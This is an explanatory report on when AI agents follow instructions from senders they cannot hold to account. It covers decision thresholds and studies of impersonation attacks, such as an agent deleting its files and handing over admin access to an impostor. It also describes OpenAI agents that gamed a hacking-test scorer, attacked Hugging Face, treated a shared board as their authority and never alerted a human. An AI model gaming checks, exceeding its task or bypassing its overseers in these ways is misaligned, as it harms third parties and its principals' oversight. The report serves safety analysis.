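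| Chance that each of the others commits a breach | Chance that an innocent agent pays | Extra expected penalty for committing a breach | Deters a gain of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 4.6 | Yes |
| 5% | 37% | 3.2 | Yes |
| 10% | 61% | 1.9 | No |
| 20% | 87% | 0.7 | No |

Collective punishment therefore works best where breaches are already rare. Once agents expect others to misbehave, collective punishment gives them a reason to commit breaches too. Even when it works, it can heavily penalize innocent agents. If each of the others has a 5% chance of committing a breach, an agent that always behaves well loses about 1.8 per round on average, nearly as much as it could have gained from a breach.

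An agent can also use collective punishment to harm its competitors. If it commits a breach, it loses 5 but its nine competitors lose 45 in total, which may be worth it to a company that wants to drive them out.

The main argument for collective punishment is that group members may know more than the owner does. If they can observe one another, the penalty gives them a reason to prevent breaches or report the culprit. This seldom applies to agents run by unrelated companies, because they usually can't see each other's messages. It would be fairer to let any agent escape the penalty by producing a reliable log showing that it did not commit the breach. The guilty agent could not do this without falsifying its log, but innocent agents whose operators kept poor records would also be penalized.

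## When should an agent follow an instruction from a sender it cannot hold to account?

An agent often has to act before anyone can establish who sent an instruction, and sometimes nobody ever will. It could ignore all such instructions, but some of them are useful. Let *s* be the chance that an instruction is sound, meaning that following it would serve the agent's principal. Let *G* be what the principal gains when the agent follows a sound instruction instead of ignoring it, and *L* what the principal loses when the agent follows an unsound one. The agent should follow if

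*s* · *G* > (1 − *s*) · *L*,

which means that *s* must be above *L*/(*G* + *L*).

Suppose an unsigned message tells agent A to pause its work for an hour because the cluster is about to restart. If the message is true, pausing saves work worth 4. If it is false, A loses an hour worth 1 and then carries on. Another unsigned message tells A to delete supposedly duplicate customer records, which would save storage worth 4. If the records are not duplicates and there is no backup, the company loses data worth 400.

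| Instruction | Gain if sound | Loss if unsound | Follow if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for an hour | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Start the merge | 1 | 7 | 87.5% |
| Delete the duplicates | 4 | 400 | 99% |

A sender with an even chance of being right can therefore get A to pause, but not to delete anything. The merge threshold is the 7/8 from the joint-task game. The obedience condition for a mediator's recommendations involves the same comparison.

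Agent A cannot estimate *s* from how often messages in general are sound, because hostile senders choose what to ask for. Suppose A gets 950 messages from honest senders and 50 from hostile ones. Five of the honest messages and 20 of the hostile ones ask for a deletion. Although 95% of all messages come from honest senders, only 20% of the deletion requests do.

### What the receiver has to trust

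The chance that an instruction is sound depends on several things about the sender, which can fail separately.

| Trust in the sender's | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Did the named sender send this? | An impostor uses the coordinator's name |
| Authority | May the sender order this? | The coordinator orders a deletion that Dana ruled out |
| Competence | Does the sender know enough? | The earthquake operator postpones maintenance without asking a technician |
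| Motives | Does the sender want what the principal wants? | The coordinator profits from a false assurance |

If A is 95% sure of each of the sender's identity, authority, competence and good intentions, and the four are independent, the chance that all four hold is 81%. That is enough for A to follow an instruction to pause, but not one to merge. Signatures and delegation credentials help establish the sender's identity and authority, but not its competence or good intentions.

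*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to a sender's credentials. In a typical task, a model receives a message that someone has approved an expense claim and decides whether to request the payment. Each task had two versions, identical except for a hidden record that made the message true or false. When the message came from an authenticated sender with delegated authority, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super became 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on a false message, and the increase for true messages was similar. The credentials therefore made the models rely more on messages that were no more likely to be true. This isn't evidence of poor judgement, because the models couldn't tell the two versions apart.

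Verifying the identity of a sender that had no authority had inconsistent effects. Claude acted on none of the false messages and Llama 4 Maverick acted on 98% of them, whether or not the identity was verified. Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to 0% with a verified identity, but rose to 83% when the message carried irrelevant metadata. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will weigh a verified identity appropriately.

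### Strangers and impostors

*Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS*, a 2025 position paper, reports that most frameworks for multi-agent systems let agents act on messages without any verification. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to trick agents that had email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual machines.

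The agents did most of what strangers asked, as long as it did not look harmful. One refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when asked. A researcher also changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already talked, the agent noticed that the account was not the owner's and refused to obey. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its own files and handed over administrative access.

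An impostor's message can also reach others through a sender they have reason to trust. A researcher using the owner's name told an agent about an invented emergency involving an accusation against a named person, and the agent emailed the accusation to its contacts. The email really came from the agent, so checking the sender's identity would not have helped the contacts.

Requests that seem harmless can also add up. When a stranger asked two agents to keep answering each other's messages, they did so for at least nine days. A receiver that follows instructions from unknown senders because each takes few resources should therefore limit the total it will use on them.

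Shapira and colleagues present these as case studies and do not estimate how often such failures happen. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studies the effect of names more systematically, with 1,890 tasks and 16 agent systems. It changes a subagent's displayed identity but not the underlying model, and finds that the label influences whose advice the other agents follow. A risky subagent can keep its influence even after other evidence contradicts it.

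### Substitutes for accountability

A receiver that cannot hold the sender to account can try to raise *s* or reduce *L*. The most direct way is to check the instruction's content. Suppose A is 90% sure that the order to delete duplicates is sound, and can run a check that lowers its payoff by 1, approves every sound deletion and catches 95% of unsound ones. If A deletes without checking, it loses 36.4 on average. If it checks first and deletes only if the order passes, it gains 0.6 on average, because an order that passes is 99.4% likely to be sound. If A were only 80% sure at the start, an order that passed would be 98.8% likely to be sound, just short of the threshold.

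An agent that cannot hold a sender to account can ask for proof. *PCM* (2026) proposes "proof-carrying messages", which include evidence recorded by someone other than the sender. For example, if one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order, the tool calls behind the request go through a signing service that the sender cannot control, so the receiver doesn't have to take the sender's word that the calls succeeded.

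Models don't always check proofs properly. When Zhu and colleagues attached invalid proofs, Nemotron and Llama still requested the action in 52% and 54% of trials, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. A simple program in the payment tool rejected every invalid proof, as its design guaranteed. The check is therefore safer in the tool than in the model. But the program accepts a false claim if enough dishonest or compromised signers endorse it. Requiring two of three signers to approve makes this harder, though it may also delay legitimate work. Under that rule, Claude acted on fewer than 1% of true claims.

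Confirming an instruction through a second channel works if the receiver uses contact details it already had. One question to the owner's known account would have exposed the impostor in the new channel. An attacker with a 10% chance of controlling each of two independent channels has a 1% chance of controlling both, but the chance is still 10% if the same password opens both.

Limiting the action reduces the harm a mistake can do. Suppose A can back up the records for 1 and restore them for 3. The gain from a sound deletion falls to 3, but the loss from an unsound one falls from 400 to 4, so the threshold drops from 99% to 57%. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) argues that systems should impose limits regardless of what the agent believes, so that the agent cannot exceed the authority delegated to it even if an attacker completely controls its output. Such limits would not have stopped the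 agent that forwarded the email, if it was allowed to send email.

Finally, A can ask its principal, Dana, whether she wants the records deleted. Her answer settles the question of authority and may reveal that the sender is mistaken. But she may be asleep, and NIST's warning about too many approval requests also applies. It makes sense for A to ask mainly when an action cannot be undone and the easier checks leave it below the threshold.

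### How well do language models weigh claims they can only partly check?

An instruction usually relies on factual claims, and a receiver rarely has time to check all of them. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this problem with a game called MixTalk. A sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and describes them to serve its own interests. Half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver can make only a few checks before it estimates all the facts. It scores points for accuracy and loses points for each check.

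The table shows the results for the game with 24 facts. The receiver's payoff is roughly its accuracy minus the cost of its checks.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
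| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that better senders tend to be worse receivers. This is true of the first four models, but GPT-4.1-mini came last in both roles. The receivers were almost equally accurate, so most of the difference in their payoffs comes from how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini did badly as a receiver mainly because it checked too much, not because senders fooled it more often.

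The researchers also varied how much the receiver could check, using Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When the receiver could check nothing, Grok invented and exaggerated much more, and the receiver was least accurate. The receiver was most accurate when it could see the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, but Grok then left out more of the unfavourable facts. A receiver with good tools for checking should therefore also ask what a message omits.

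Receivers can learn to check more efficiently. Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok, as a receiver, a budget and a summary of how often the best receivers in their tournament had checked each kind of fact. In the larger game, the cost of its checks fell by 19% and its payoff rose by 6.5%, but in the smaller game its payoff rose by only 0.8%. The experiment reused the senders' original messages, so it does not show how senders would respond to a receiver whose habits they could learn.

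### Coordination on a shared message board

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 show what a large group can do when most messages come from senders that nobody can hold to account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how these agents organised themselves. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

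OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skills, and many had tasks that could not be solved as instructed. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. The agents chose their own names, and anyone could post under any name. An agent disappeared when its run ended, so it had little reputation to protect.

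One agent nevertheless became a coordinator. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. The agent that founded the board had the same task and less budget left, so it treated the newcomer as its successor and handed over its notes. While PHASEONE[big] was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed work on. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 15% to 49%.

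The agents also developed conventions for shared work. "HOLD" asked others to leave something alone, "VETO" blocked a proposal, and an "owner" was in charge of a file or project. In one case, a shared file vanished and its owner did not respond. Another agent looked up how long others had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent. In another case, an agent asked the board for permission to email a stranger and request access to data. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

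These conventions sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky step but allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto, so the lack of a reply was almost no evidence that others agreed. Another found that someone had changed its team's shared work despite its HOLD. Obeying a HOLD usually only delays the work, so it can make sense even when the sender is unknown, but an agent in a hurry may consider the delay worse than the risk of ignoring the HOLD.

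Near the end, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted response. Agents then began to sign important messages. At least 19 posted public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the messages on the board. The signatures linked messages to one another but not to any principal. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

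Some agents kept promises to their own disadvantage. Coordinators recruited volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' chances of completing their own tasks. One volunteer promised to take part and then tried to delay, and another agent urged it to "please honor commit". The volunteer seems to have gone ahead, citing fairness among its reasons. But it also believed its task was probably lost already, so it had less to lose by keeping the promise.

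### Why did the agents follow one another?

Shared aims explain much of the cooperation. An AI classifier assigned one or more motives to each of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in its busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97, an assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help others in 21. Most therefore had their own reason to do what the others suggested, like players in a coordination game. But shared aims do not explain why some agents ran experiments whose results they would never see.

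The agents ignored holds and overwrote one another's work, even though about 95% of them ran on the same internal research model (the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol). Agents that share a model may interpret messages the same way and predict one another easily.

Training may also have contributed. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they treated strangers' requests as instructions and helped without any benefit to themselves. This is only a plausible guess, because the investigation did not cover training. All three explanations could be true, and there was no comparison group of agents with different aims, models or training.

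The evidence has other weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues delegated much of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agents it was studying. They warn that it may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. The model had also taken part in the incident, and they could not rule out that it deceived them. Their records cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board, but include only agents that interacted with the board. The records therefore cannot show how likely agents in general are to follow a stranger's instruction.

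The case shows that a large group can divide up work without verified identities or formal sanctions when its members want the same thing. It is much weaker evidence about groups with conflicting interests. The impersonation that prompted the signatures was an accident, and a hostile sender with a convincing name might have done far more damage.

The cooperation also served the agents' own aims at the expense of their principal and Hugging Face. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. In three to six cases they considered alerting a human, but none did, and some treated the board as the authority to consult. An agent that counted only its own score and its peers' scores could conclude that an assignment was worth following, but the same assignment harmed Hugging Face even if it came from a competent sender using its real name.
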